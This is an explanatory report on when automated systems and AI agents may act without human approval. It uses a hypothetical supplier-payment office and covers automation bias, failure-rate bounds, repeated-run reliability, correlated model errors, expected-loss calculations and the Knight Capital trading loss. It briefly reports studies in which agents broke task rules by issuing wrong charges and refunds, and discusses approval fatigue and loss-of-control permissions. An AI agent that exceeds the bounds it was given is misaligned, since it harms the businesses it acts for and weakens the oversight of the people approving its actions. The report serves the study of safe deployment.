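# Rare failures in reliable automation: when a system may act on its own, and where people should approve its actions

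## When an automated system stops advising and starts acting

Some automated systems only advise. They flag a suspicious transaction or suggest a diagnosis, and a person decides what to do. Other systems act, sending the money or changing the dose themselves. Bad advice does harm only if someone follows it, but a mistaken action takes effect unless something stops or reverses it. Deciding which actions a system may take alone is hardest when the system is nearly always right, because its failures are too rare to count easily and the people watching it get little practice at catching them.

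AI agents have made it an everyday decision whether to let a system act on its own. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a bank's payment interface, whereas a chatbot only answers. The payments company Stripe reports that it merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes each week, after people review them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how banks might describe and test their agents, cites this figure.

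### One payment system, three arrangements

Consider a hypothetical manufacturer with many suppliers and one accounts clerk who pays them. The company buys a system that compares incoming invoices with orders and delivery notes. At first the system recommends payments. Over a few years, the company lets it prepare payments for the clerk's approval, and eventually send them. Now suppose a fraudster poses as a real supplier and writes to announce a new bank account, and the system accepts the letter as genuine.

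While the system only recommends payments, the clerk must open the bank's website and type in the new account number before the money can reach the fraudster. Typing is slow enough that she may notice something odd about the number. If she pays anyway, her manager will ask her about it, because she made the payment.

Once the system prepares payments, the clerk sees a list of filled-in transfers and a button to approve them. The error still takes effect only if she presses the button, and the approval is in her name, although she chose none of the details. She no longer has to handle the account number, and the list may not even show it. She can take as long as she likes, but in practice she spends only a few seconds on each row, and that is all the time she has to notice the error.

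When the system sends payments itself, the error takes effect unless someone stops it, and the bank's processing times determine how long that person has. Responsibility is also harder to assign. The clerk never saw the payment, and the manager who gave the system access to the bank account and set its payment limits now answers for a decision made months earlier about payments in general.

The advice-to-action boundary is the point in a process where a system's output takes effect without a person carrying it out. It applies to each step separately, not to the system as a whole. An action point is a single step at which a system changes something outside itself, and the payment office has at least two: sending a payment and changing a supplier's bank details in the company's records. A company could easily require a person to approve payments but let the system update bank details on its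 own, since no money moves at that step. The fraudulent details would then be in the records before the clerk saw anything, so the payment she approved would match them.

A description of a system's job doesn't reliably show where the system can act. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a policy that specifies read-only access while the credential in use also permits changes. They also point out that several agents can together perform an action that none could perform alone, as when one retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it. The manufacturer therefore has to examine what the system's passwords and connections allow in combination.

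### Four stages, and levels within each

The best-known map of this territory comes from research on aviation and other control work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different extent. In the payment office the stages are these:

- gathering information, such as fetching invoices from a mailbox;
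- analysing it, which here means matching invoices with orders and working out what the company owes;
- choosing an action, that is, pay, hold or query;
- executing the action by sending the transfer.

The degree of automation is how much of the whole task the machine does across the stages. In the gathering stage, a system with a low level of automation might sort the mailbox, while one with a high level might hide the messages it rates irrelevant. In analysis, the levels range from adding up totals to producing a single judgement that an invoice is sound. Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale for choosing an action, and its upper half also covers execution.

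| Level | What the system does | In the payment office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The clerk works out what to pay |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Every open invoice appears, with "pay", "hold" and "query" beside it |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | "Query" disappears where the papers match |
| 4 | Suggests one option | "Pay this invoice" |
| 5 | Executes the suggestion if a person approves | The transfer goes when the clerk presses the button |
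| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then executes | The transfer goes at four o'clock unless the clerk cancels it |
| 7 | Executes, then always informs the person | The clerk gets a list of what went out |
| 8 | Executes, and informs the person only on request | The clerk can look up past transfers |
| 9 | Executes, and informs the person only if the system so decides | The clerk hears only about transfers that the system rates unusual |
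| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the person | Transfers go out and no one hears of them |

The arrangement in which the system recommends is at level 4, and the one in which it prepares is at level 5. The one in which it sends could be at any level from 6 up.

The division into stages matters because high automation early in a task can undo the control that a person appears to keep later. A clerk may make every final choice but see only the invoices the system selected and the summary it wrote. She can't choose an invoice it left out or consider details missing from its summary. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and the clerk's job has changed from paying suppliers to checking a system that pays them.

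Some researchers prefer a single scale to a separate level for every stage. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at Microsoft about how much autonomy they would accept from AI, and used one five-level scale so that they could compare very different tasks. That is a fair reason in a survey, but a single scale fits less well with how people describe their own wishes. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of adults across 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, found that participants distinguished between how much of a task the AI should execute, how much it should lead, and who should have final authority. Someone granting permissions also needs this detail, because the manufacturer cannot tell from "Level 4" whether the system may write to the supplier records.

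### Between advice and action

Levels 5 and 6 of the table can look identical on the clerk's screen. Both show her the same transfers and let her stop any of them, but they differ in what happens if she does nothing. At level 5 a forgotten payment is not sent, which at worst annoys a supplier, while at level 6 it goes out at four o'clock whether or not she has checked it. A default that executes unless someone vetoes it therefore lies between advice and action. How close it is to either depends on details such as the veto period, since three working days with a reminder leave the clerk far more control than ten minutes.

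It is therefore better to think of the boundary between advice and action as a range. Choudhuri and colleagues describe two boundaries within it. At the action boundary, AI moves from suggesting work to producing it, but a person must still approve the result before it takes effect. At the decision-making boundary, that approval becomes optional. Among the 448 developers whose answers they analysed, those who felt more accountable for a task had lower odds of letting AI act on it. However, developers were more willing to hand over decisions on mentally demanding tasks. The researchers inferred these preferences from written answers, and the preferences do not establish which arrangement is safe. The second finding is still a little worrying, because people may be most willing to give up approval of the work that is hardest to check.

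Software settings alone do not determine how much autonomy a system has. Hsu and colleagues propose five tiers of autonomy, T0 to T4, defined by what the agent does and by who or what takes over when it cannot continue. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. If the approval log shows people accepting everything by reflex, as when the manufacturer's clerk presses "approve all" every Friday, Hsu and colleagues class the deployment as T3, whatever its configuration and even if nobody decided to move it up a tier.

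### How the clerk can miss an error

Automation bias is the tendency to follow or accept an automated output while discounting evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, which attributes the bias to people using the machine's cue as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. The bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong automated instruction. For example, the system marks a duplicate invoice "pay", and a clerk pays it again even though she half remembers paying it last month. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, the system gives no warning about a fraudster's account number, so the clerk does not check it, as she would have done without the system.

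*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. The system was not AI, and it took no action against anyone. People accepted its figures despite substantial evidence to the contrary, and preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. Limiting a system to advice therefore does not guarantee safety if nobody is prepared to doubt the advice.

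Complacency is reduced monitoring of automation that has usually been right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire to measure people's tendency towards complacency, lists three elements that most definitions share: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less than they should, and failures result. A clerk who used to open every invoice and now opens one in twenty is complacent in this sense if errors get through as a result. Her behaviour may still be a reasonable response to a year without a single mistake.

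Approval fatigue is a decline in attention caused by the number of approval requests, so it could set in even if the clerk distrusts the system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that users of agents want the task done but are also supposed to check how the agent does it. Our clerk wants the suppliers paid before the weekend, and she is also the only person checking for errors before the payments reach the bank. Mitchell and colleagues connect this with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more the machine does, the more its operator loses the skill and awareness needed to step in. After some years of approving lists, the clerk may no longer recognize any supplier's account number.

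### Stopping an action, and undoing it

A human gate is a step at which an action cannot proceed until a person approves it. Level 5 in the table has a gate, but level 6 does not, because the transfer proceeds without the clerk's approval. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major platforms for building agents have independently adopted the same pattern, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a person, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. A gate can also let the person change an action instead of only approving or rejecting it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents has a simple confirmation and, for harder cases, a "return of control", which allows such changes before anything runs. In the payment office, the clerk could use it to correct an account number instead of rejecting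 the transfer.

The other protection is the ability to reverse an action after the system has taken it. An action is reversible if someone with the authority and means can restore the previous state. For example, if the system wrongly deletes a draft payment, the deletion is reversible if the clerk can restore the draft from a bin. But if only an administrator can restore it and he is away until Monday, the deletion can't be reversed in time for a payment due this week. The undo window is the time during which an action can still be cancelled or reversed. A transfer scheduled at noon and released at four has an undo window of four hours.

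After that the company can only hope for compensation, a later action that offsets an effect without restoring the previous state. A supplier whom the system has paid twice will probably send a refund, but the company will have been short of cash in the meantime and staff will have spent time resolving the error. A fraudster would not return the money. Errors at the same action point can therefore differ completely in how much the company recovers, so it is prudent to classify the action by the worst one. Hsu and colleagues rate drafting and recommending as fully reversible, trading within a cancellation window as partially reversible, and moving funds as irreversible.

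### Reliability and safety

Reliability here means how often a system is right, while safety concerns what happens when it is wrong. A payment system that makes an error in one draft out of ten is unreliable, but it is fairly safe if it can only produce drafts. A system that almost never errs but can send any sum to any account is reliable and may be dangerous. Similarly, Hsu and colleagues rate a fully autonomous agent that can only read as a lower risk, judged by its actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They add that sensitive data can raise the reading agent's risk considerably. They use "reliability" more broadly, to include whether an agent stays within its intended bounds. Anyone comparing documents from different suppliers should check which sense is meant.

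Three quantities distinguish the two ideas. The failure rate, p, is the probability that a given action is wrong, and it measures reliability. The catch rate, d, is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops before they take effect. The loss, L, is the harm done by a wrong action that nobody stops. An escaped error is a wrong action that passes review and takes effect, such as the transfer to the fraudster that the clerk approves. A better system lowers p but doesn't change L, and it may well reduce d, because a clerk who never sees an error stops looking for one.

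A buyer also cannot yet get a guaranteed p. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that mature safety-critical industries often require systems to meet quantifiable reliability thresholds, but that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Its discussion of how people might lose control of AI lists a system's permissions, including permission to initiate financial transactions, among the factors that determine how severe the outcome could be. The manufacturer can set these permissions today, even if it does not fully understand the model inside the product.

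The manufacturer's order of work matters. It has to estimate the failure rate at each action point before it can estimate what the failures cost, and it needs that cost to decide which failures deserve a person's time. Next it has to predict what share of errors the clerk will catch, because almost any arrangement looks acceptable if she is assumed to catch them all. It should make actions reversible before deciding where to require approval, because a delay on payments to newly changed accounts, for example, may take many requests off the clerk's list and leave her more attention for the rest. The manufacturer then requires human approval where an error would still be costly and final. Finally, it tests these approvals by giving the clerk payments known to be wrong and counting how many she stops.

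## Estimating how often a reliable system will fail

Suppose the manufacturer tests its payment system on 1,000 past invoices, and the system handles 998 of them correctly. This 99.8% accuracy doesn't show that the system can safely pay suppliers on its own, because the two errors could be the only invoices in the test from suppliers that had recently changed bank accounts. The system would then have failed on every test invoice of the kind a fraudster would send, yet handling both correctly would have raised its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

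Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object to single accuracy scores on similar grounds. Such a score counts a formatting error the same as a deleted file. An agent that fails on a few predictable tasks can also get the same score as one that fails at random.

### Per action, per task or per month

A failure rate needs a unit to be useful. If one payment in 1,000 goes wrong and the company makes 500 payments a month, it should expect a wrong payment about every two months. If the agent takes 20 actions to process an invoice and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it will process only about 98% of invoices without an error. The rate per action is more useful for granting permissions, because a company grants them at the points where the agent acts. A manager who wants to know how many failures to expect needs the rate per month, which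 accounts for volume.

The choice is harder when someone can try repeatedly. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that a test record with no bad outcomes is evidence about single attempts, whereas the risk in use comes from a whole campaign of them. That risk depends heavily on whether a failed attempt erases earlier progress. A fraudster who must pass four checks, with a one-in-ten chance at each, needs about 11,000 attempts on average if every refusal sends him back to the start, but only 40 if he keeps the checks he has passed. A company that expects people to try repeatedly should therefore estimate the failure rate per campaign as well as per attempt.

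### The rule of three

A system can pass every test and still have a failure rate above zero. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained to surgeons how high that rate could be, at a time when some of them were claiming no deaths or complications in their series of operations. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, then all n trials succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

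(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the failure rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one failure. The approximation is good even for small samples. At 20 trials it gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14%.

Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The smallest series was compatible with a true rate as high as 12 in 100, and the largest with a rate as high as 4 in 1,000.

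A tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 actions. The manufacturer makes 500 payments a month, so it would take five years to collect that many. It would also have to keep the same version of the system all that time, because the record of an old version is weak evidence about a new one.

A test needs more trials if it allows for even one failure. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with systems trained by trial and error, gives the number of trials for a much easier target, a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence: 45 with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. By the same method, showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 47,000 trials if one of them fails. The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance. A tester who continues after a failure until the figures look acceptable gives the system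 several chances to pass, so the 95% confidence no longer holds.

Treating an upper bound as a prediction can also lead to underestimating a different risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a newborn girl who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on the test's false-positive rate. Using the rule-of-three bound for that rate gave a 1.8% chance, while using the paper's best estimate, which combined the record with expert opinion, gave 5.3%. The bound gave the lower figure because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of illness.

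Winkler and colleagues recommend using the full range of plausible failure rates in later calculations. This requires an assumption about the rate before any testing, and they show that when tests find no failures, several supposedly neutral assumptions give very different answers. The manufacturer can use the upper bound to judge whether the test evidence is enough to justify a permission, but to calculate expected loss, it also needs a realistic average rate.

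### Small rates over many actions

If a system is 99.9% reliable per action, the chance that it completes 500 actions without a failure is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. The company therefore has a 39% chance of at least one failure in a month of 500 payments. To bring that chance below 1%, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 50,000 per payment, and demonstrating that rate would take roughly 150,000 trials without a failure.

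Systems usually handle far more cases in use than in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) identifies this difference in scale as a reason tests miss failures even when the test cases resemble real ones. Suppose the manufacturer runs n trials without a failure and then lets the system make n real payments. At the highest failure rate the rule of three allows, the chance of at least one wrong payment is 95%. Someone who considered every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely before the trials would estimate the chance at about 50%.

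### When trials are not independent

These calculations assume that the test cases come from the same mix as real use, and that failures are independent of one another. Neither assumption is safe in the payment office. Past invoices are a convenient test set, but the clerk may have thrown away suspicious letters, so the archive may contain fewer of them than arrived. Passing any number of trials on the archive would not show how the system handles the discarded letters.

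Failures also cluster. Suppose a system handles 500 payments a month and gets one in 1,000 wrong on average. If the errors are independent, about 39% of months contain at least one. But the same average could come from a system that makes no errors in ordinary months and gets 250 payments wrong in one month out of 500, after a rare change to the invoice format. A tester who sampled only ordinary months would never see a failure. Similarly, running 100 invoices 300 times each tests only 100 different situations, so it does not provide 30,000 independent trials.

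Errors are also dependent when agents are copies of one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested agents on yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that the errors of agents built on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. At that level, ten copies provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, against 70.2% for one agent alone. The difference is within the margin of error, but the other nine copies clearly added no large benefit.

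Having a second copy of a system check the first lowers the failure rate much less if their errors are correlated. If each copy errs once in 100 cases and the errors are independent, both err together once in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.68, both err in about 68 cases out of 10,000. Correlations from forecasting may not carry over to invoices, so these numbers are only an illustration, but multiplying the two error rates is plainly an unsafe way to estimate how often both copies err.

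Buying the second model from another company may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although some answers may have leaked into the training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that two models will agree more often than chance predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, even if neither influences the other. Whatever the cause of the correlation, the manufacturer's checker is weakest on the invoices that the payment system gets wrong.

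*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, which is closer to what a checker needs to know. If two systems misread an account number in a letter, comparing their answers exposes the error unless both give the same wrong number, in which case the payment goes through.

### Running the same task several times

An agent may respond differently each time it attempts the same task, so one successful run shows only that it can succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k (said "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task. The tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With four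 successes in five runs and k = 2, that is 6/10, or 60%. The tester then averages the estimates across tasks.

The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and in this example it is 100%. It suits programming, where a developer can run tests on several attempts and keep one that works. It is the wrong measure for payments, because the company can't send five transfers and then keep only a correct one.

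*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a model that succeeded on 81.6% of retail tasks in one run but only 56.1% in all four runs. If every task had been equally hard and every run independent, the model would have succeeded on 44% of tasks in all four runs. The higher actual rate shows that the failures were concentrated in particular tasks.

Later researchers have tried to separate consistency from ability. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the success rate for one run. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The table applies these measures to two imaginary agents. Agent A solves the same half of the tasks on every run, while Agent B has a 50% chance of solving each task.

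| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one run | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in three runs (pass@3) | 50% | 87.5% |
| Success in all three runs (pass^3) | 50% | 12.5% |
| pass^3 divided by success in one run | 1 | 0.25 |
| Outcome consistency (Rabanser and colleagues) | 1 | 0 |

Agent A is far easier to use safely, provided its owner can find out which half of the tasks it fails on. If the owner assigns it tasks from that half, it will fail every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore reports which tasks an agent solves on every run and which it solves only on some. It also compares the number of successes per task, so that a rise from one success to two still counts as progress.

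In the broadest of these studies, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They repeated every task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose. Their twelve measures cover consistency, robustness to such changes, predictability and safety.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on the assistant tasks. Most models coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models broke fewer of the rules the researchers set for the airline tasks, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

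Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They also acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do. The test is also too small to measure rare failures. It has 26 tasks, each run five times, for a total of 130 runs. Even if an agent succeeded in every run, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 2.3%, or higher if repeated runs of a task are not independent. Measures like these can rule out an agent that is clearly too erratic to act alone, but they cannot show that an agent's failure rate is as low as 1 in 10,000.

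### Success half the time and success most of the time

The best-known figures for AI agents' progress describe a much lower standard of reliability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, defined as the time a human expert would need. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR runs each agent six times on every task, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that predicts success from task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

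In May 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, at 16 hours or more. The 80% horizon was a little over three hours, according to a second-hand source, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of at least about five. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain. An 80% success rate is still low for an agent acting alone. If it attempts five independent three-hour tasks, the chance that it completes all of them is about one in three.

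METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the true horizon at higher reliability to follow a similar trend over time, but that does not tell us how long the horizon is.

METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the older model GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon describes something between Agent A and Agent B. METR also counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Paying 500 invoices is likewise a short task repeated, so the manufacturer can learn almost nothing from a 16-hour horizon about how often a payment will be wrong.

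### A procedure for the payment office

The manufacturer can learn a good deal without waiting five years. It should first define failure by its consequence, for example "money reached an account that does not belong to the supplier". Misspelt payment references then belong in a separate count with its own bound. The company should count a wrong payment even if the clerk would have stopped it, because otherwise it cannot separate the system's failure rate, p, from the clerk's catch rate, d.

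It should then sample unusual cases deliberately. Say that one payment in 100 goes to a changed account. A random sample of 3,600 payments would contain about 36 of these, and if all went well the upper bound for changed accounts would be about 8%. If the company instead tests 3,000 ordinary payments and 600 to changed accounts, again without a failure, the bounds are 0.1% and 0.5%. Weighting them by how often each kind occurs gives about 0.10% overall, slightly worse than the 0.08% from the random sample, but the company now knows far more about the payments it fears. (Each bound has 95% confidence by itself. For 95% confidence in both together, 3.7/n is a safe replacement for 3/n.)

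Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, allow the same kind of oversampling and correct for it by weighting each case by how much more or less common it is in real use than in testing, which requires the tester to know those proportions. Their main concern is failures of a kind nobody has thought of, and they calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next session contains a new type of failure. The bound remains valid however often the tester checks it and whenever she stops, so testing until the figures look good does not invalidate it.

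Li and colleagues tried the method on records of real coding sessions, with 538 categories of failure. Bringing the bound below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average, and 10% is still 1,000 times higher than 1 in 10,000. Using a cheap automated judge, checked against correct labels on a sample of sessions, cut the correct labels needed from 3,045 to 896 but raised the sessions needed to 8,943. Li and colleagues also concede that their bound ignores how much harm a failure does, and that sampling cannot limit the expected harm from an event too rare to observe if that harm has no upper limit.

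Near misses can help forecast failures even when a test contains none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) both describe scoring each test case by how close it came to failure, such as by the probability of a harmful response, and using the highest scores to forecast the worst cases in a much larger number of real ones. The forecast can be wrong if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. In the payment office, a near miss might be a transfer to a wrong account that the bank rejected because the name did not match. Hsu and colleagues recommend recording an agent's blocked attempts at prohibited actions, the severity of its errors, and the time taken to return to a safe state. They would keep these figures separate instead of combining them into one score, and set the minimum acceptable results before testing. Since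 provoking severe failures can be dangerous, the company should run such tests on a copy of the system with no connection to the bank.

The result should be an upper bound on the failure rate, stated with the conditions of the trials. "No errors found" or "99.9% accurate" is not enough. The manufacturer could write that, with 95% confidence, at most 1 in 200 payments to changed accounts goes wrong, based on 600 error-free trials of the current version with letters in English. If the supplier updates the model or the manufacturer starts buying from abroad, the manufacturer needs new trials before it can rely on that figure again.

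## Calculating what a rare failure costs

Knowing that at most 1 in 200 payments to changed accounts goes wrong doesn't tell the manufacturer whether to worry. That depends on how many of the wrong payments the clerk stops and what the others cost. The expected loss per action, meaning the average over a very large number of actions, combines these:

expected loss = p × [(1 − d) × L + d × c] + h

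As before, p is the failure rate, d is the catch rate and L is the loss from a wrong action that nobody stops. The formula adds two costs that are usually smaller. A caught error costs c, because the clerk has to phone the supplier, correct the record and perhaps pay a late fee. Reviewing an action costs h, mostly in the clerk's time, and the company pays this for every action.

The bracket gives the average cost of a wrong action, where a share d of wrong actions are caught and cost c each, and the rest, 1 − d, cost L each. Suppose 5% of payments are wrong, the clerk catches 80% of them, an escaped error costs $1,000, a caught one costs $20 and a review costs 50 cents. The expected loss is 0.05 × ($200 + $16) + $0.50, or $11.30 per payment, and escaped errors account for $10 of it. The rest of this section sets c and h to zero to keep the arithmetic simple. Leaving out h would be a mistake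 for a system that was wrong only once in 10,000 payments of this size, because the clerk's time would cost more than the errors.

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who warns about reliable automation may mean that a larger share of errors goes undetected, that each failure costs more, or that the total loss rises. Any of these can be true without the others, but only a higher total loss is a reason to prefer the less reliable system. The table compares three arrangements in the payment office, using invented numbers.

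| | Advice | More reliable | More reliable, with larger payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (p) | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Catch rate (d) | 80% | 15% | 15% |
| Loss per escaped error (L) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Wrong payments in 10,000 | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Escaped errors in 10,000 | 100 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Expected loss per payment | $10 | $4.25 | $42.50 |

When the system becomes more reliable, the share of errors that escape rises from 20% to 85%. A manager who looked only at the clerk's record would think the change a disaster. But there are so few errors left that the number escaping falls by more than half, and the company loses $4.25 per payment instead of $10. (The drop in d is an assumption here. The experiments on whether people really catch fewer errors as errors become rarer come in the next section.)

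Now suppose the manufacturer is pleased with the system and lets it make larger payments. The clerk misses as many errors as before, but each costs ten times as much, so the loss per payment is more than four times what it was under advice. At 500 payments a month, the company loses $21,250 instead of $5,000. With p at 0.5% and d at 15%, the expected loss per payment passes the original $10 once L exceeds about $2,350, so a 2.4-fold increase in the average cost of an escaped error is enough to cancel a tenfold improvement in reliability.

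### How much harm inattention can do

If the clerk used to catch a share d of the errors, she missed 1 − d. She can't miss more than all of them, so inattention can multiply the missed errors by at most 1/(1 − d), which is five at a catch rate of 80%. A tenfold fall in the error rate p therefore at least halves the total, as long as the loss per missed error, L, stays the same. If she approved every payment unread, 0.5% of them would go through with errors at $1,000 each, an average loss of $5 per payment instead of $10. If the total rises above $10 despite the fall in p, L must have risen.

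The bound is looser when the reviewer was very good to begin with. A clerk who caught 95% of errors let through one in 20, so inattention could multiply the escaped errors by 20. Even if p fell tenfold, the manufacturer could then lose twice as much as before. It should compare the improvement in p with 1/(1 − d), using the clerk's actual catch rate. If it assumes she caught nearly everything when she didn't, it will overestimate the potential loss from her inattention.

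The bound applies to the loss per payment, so if automation makes payments so cheap that the company sends three times as many, the monthly loss can rise even with p, d and L unchanged. L is also an average over different kinds of error, so it can rise even if nobody gives the system more power. Suppose that 450 of the original 500 wrong payments were misread invoices costing $100 each and the other 50 were frauds costing $9,100 each. The average is $1,000, as in the table. If the supplier then fixes the misreadings but not the frauds, p falls tenfold and L rises to $9,100. The clerk now checks less carefully and catches only 15% of errors, so the expected loss is about $38.70 per payment, although no single error has become more expensive.

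### Authority, speed and delay

One fault can cause many wrong actions. It is then easier to count the fault as a single failure and include all the damage in L. The estimate of p must also count faults, not wrong actions, or the company will count the repeated payments twice. L is then roughly the amount at stake in each action, multiplied by the number of wrong actions before someone stops the system, plus the cost of putting things right. Wider authority raises the amount at stake, while machine speed and late discovery raise the number of wrong actions.

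All three contributed to the losses of Knight Capital, an American broker, on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. An old function in the router used a counter to stop sending the small orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest the old function. In July 2012 it installed new code that was switched on by the same setting as the old function. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second technician to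 check the installation.

On 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started the old function, which no longer had a counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million, or about $2.2 million per customer order.

Knight's written limits had suggested a much smaller loss. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in others. Its main tool for monitoring risk relied on a person to watch it but did not display the limits. Similarly, a policy in the payment office that payments over $5,000 need a manager's signature would not reduce L unless the software or the bank refused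 to send such payments without one.

Knight's system sent mistaken orders far faster than a person could. At one order a second, a person would need 46 days without a break to send 4 million. So many orders also changed the market. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so multiplying the cost of one mistaken order by the number of orders would not have given the total loss. Errors in the payment office could interact too. A few hundred duplicate payments on the same afternoon could empty the account just before wages are due, while a single one would only be a nuisance.

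Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails identifying the router and the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw the position growing but couldn't quickly find the source. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, which started the old function on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router from the market. According to the SEC, a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event.

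A slower process gives people more time to respond, but its errors can stay hidden for longer. If the payment system accepts a fraudster's bank details, every later payment to that supplier goes to the fraudster until the real supplier complains. If the payments are $1,000 a week and the supplier complains after ten weeks, the loss is $10,000, the value of L in the last column of the table, even though nobody has raised a payment limit.

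Automation can cause the delay. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects, so operators see no trend until the process is beyond control. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. A payment system might hide a fault this way if it edited each order to match the supplier's invoice whenever the difference was small. The clerk would never see a mismatch, even if one supplier had been adding 2% to every bill for a year.

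### Lost skill and missing staff

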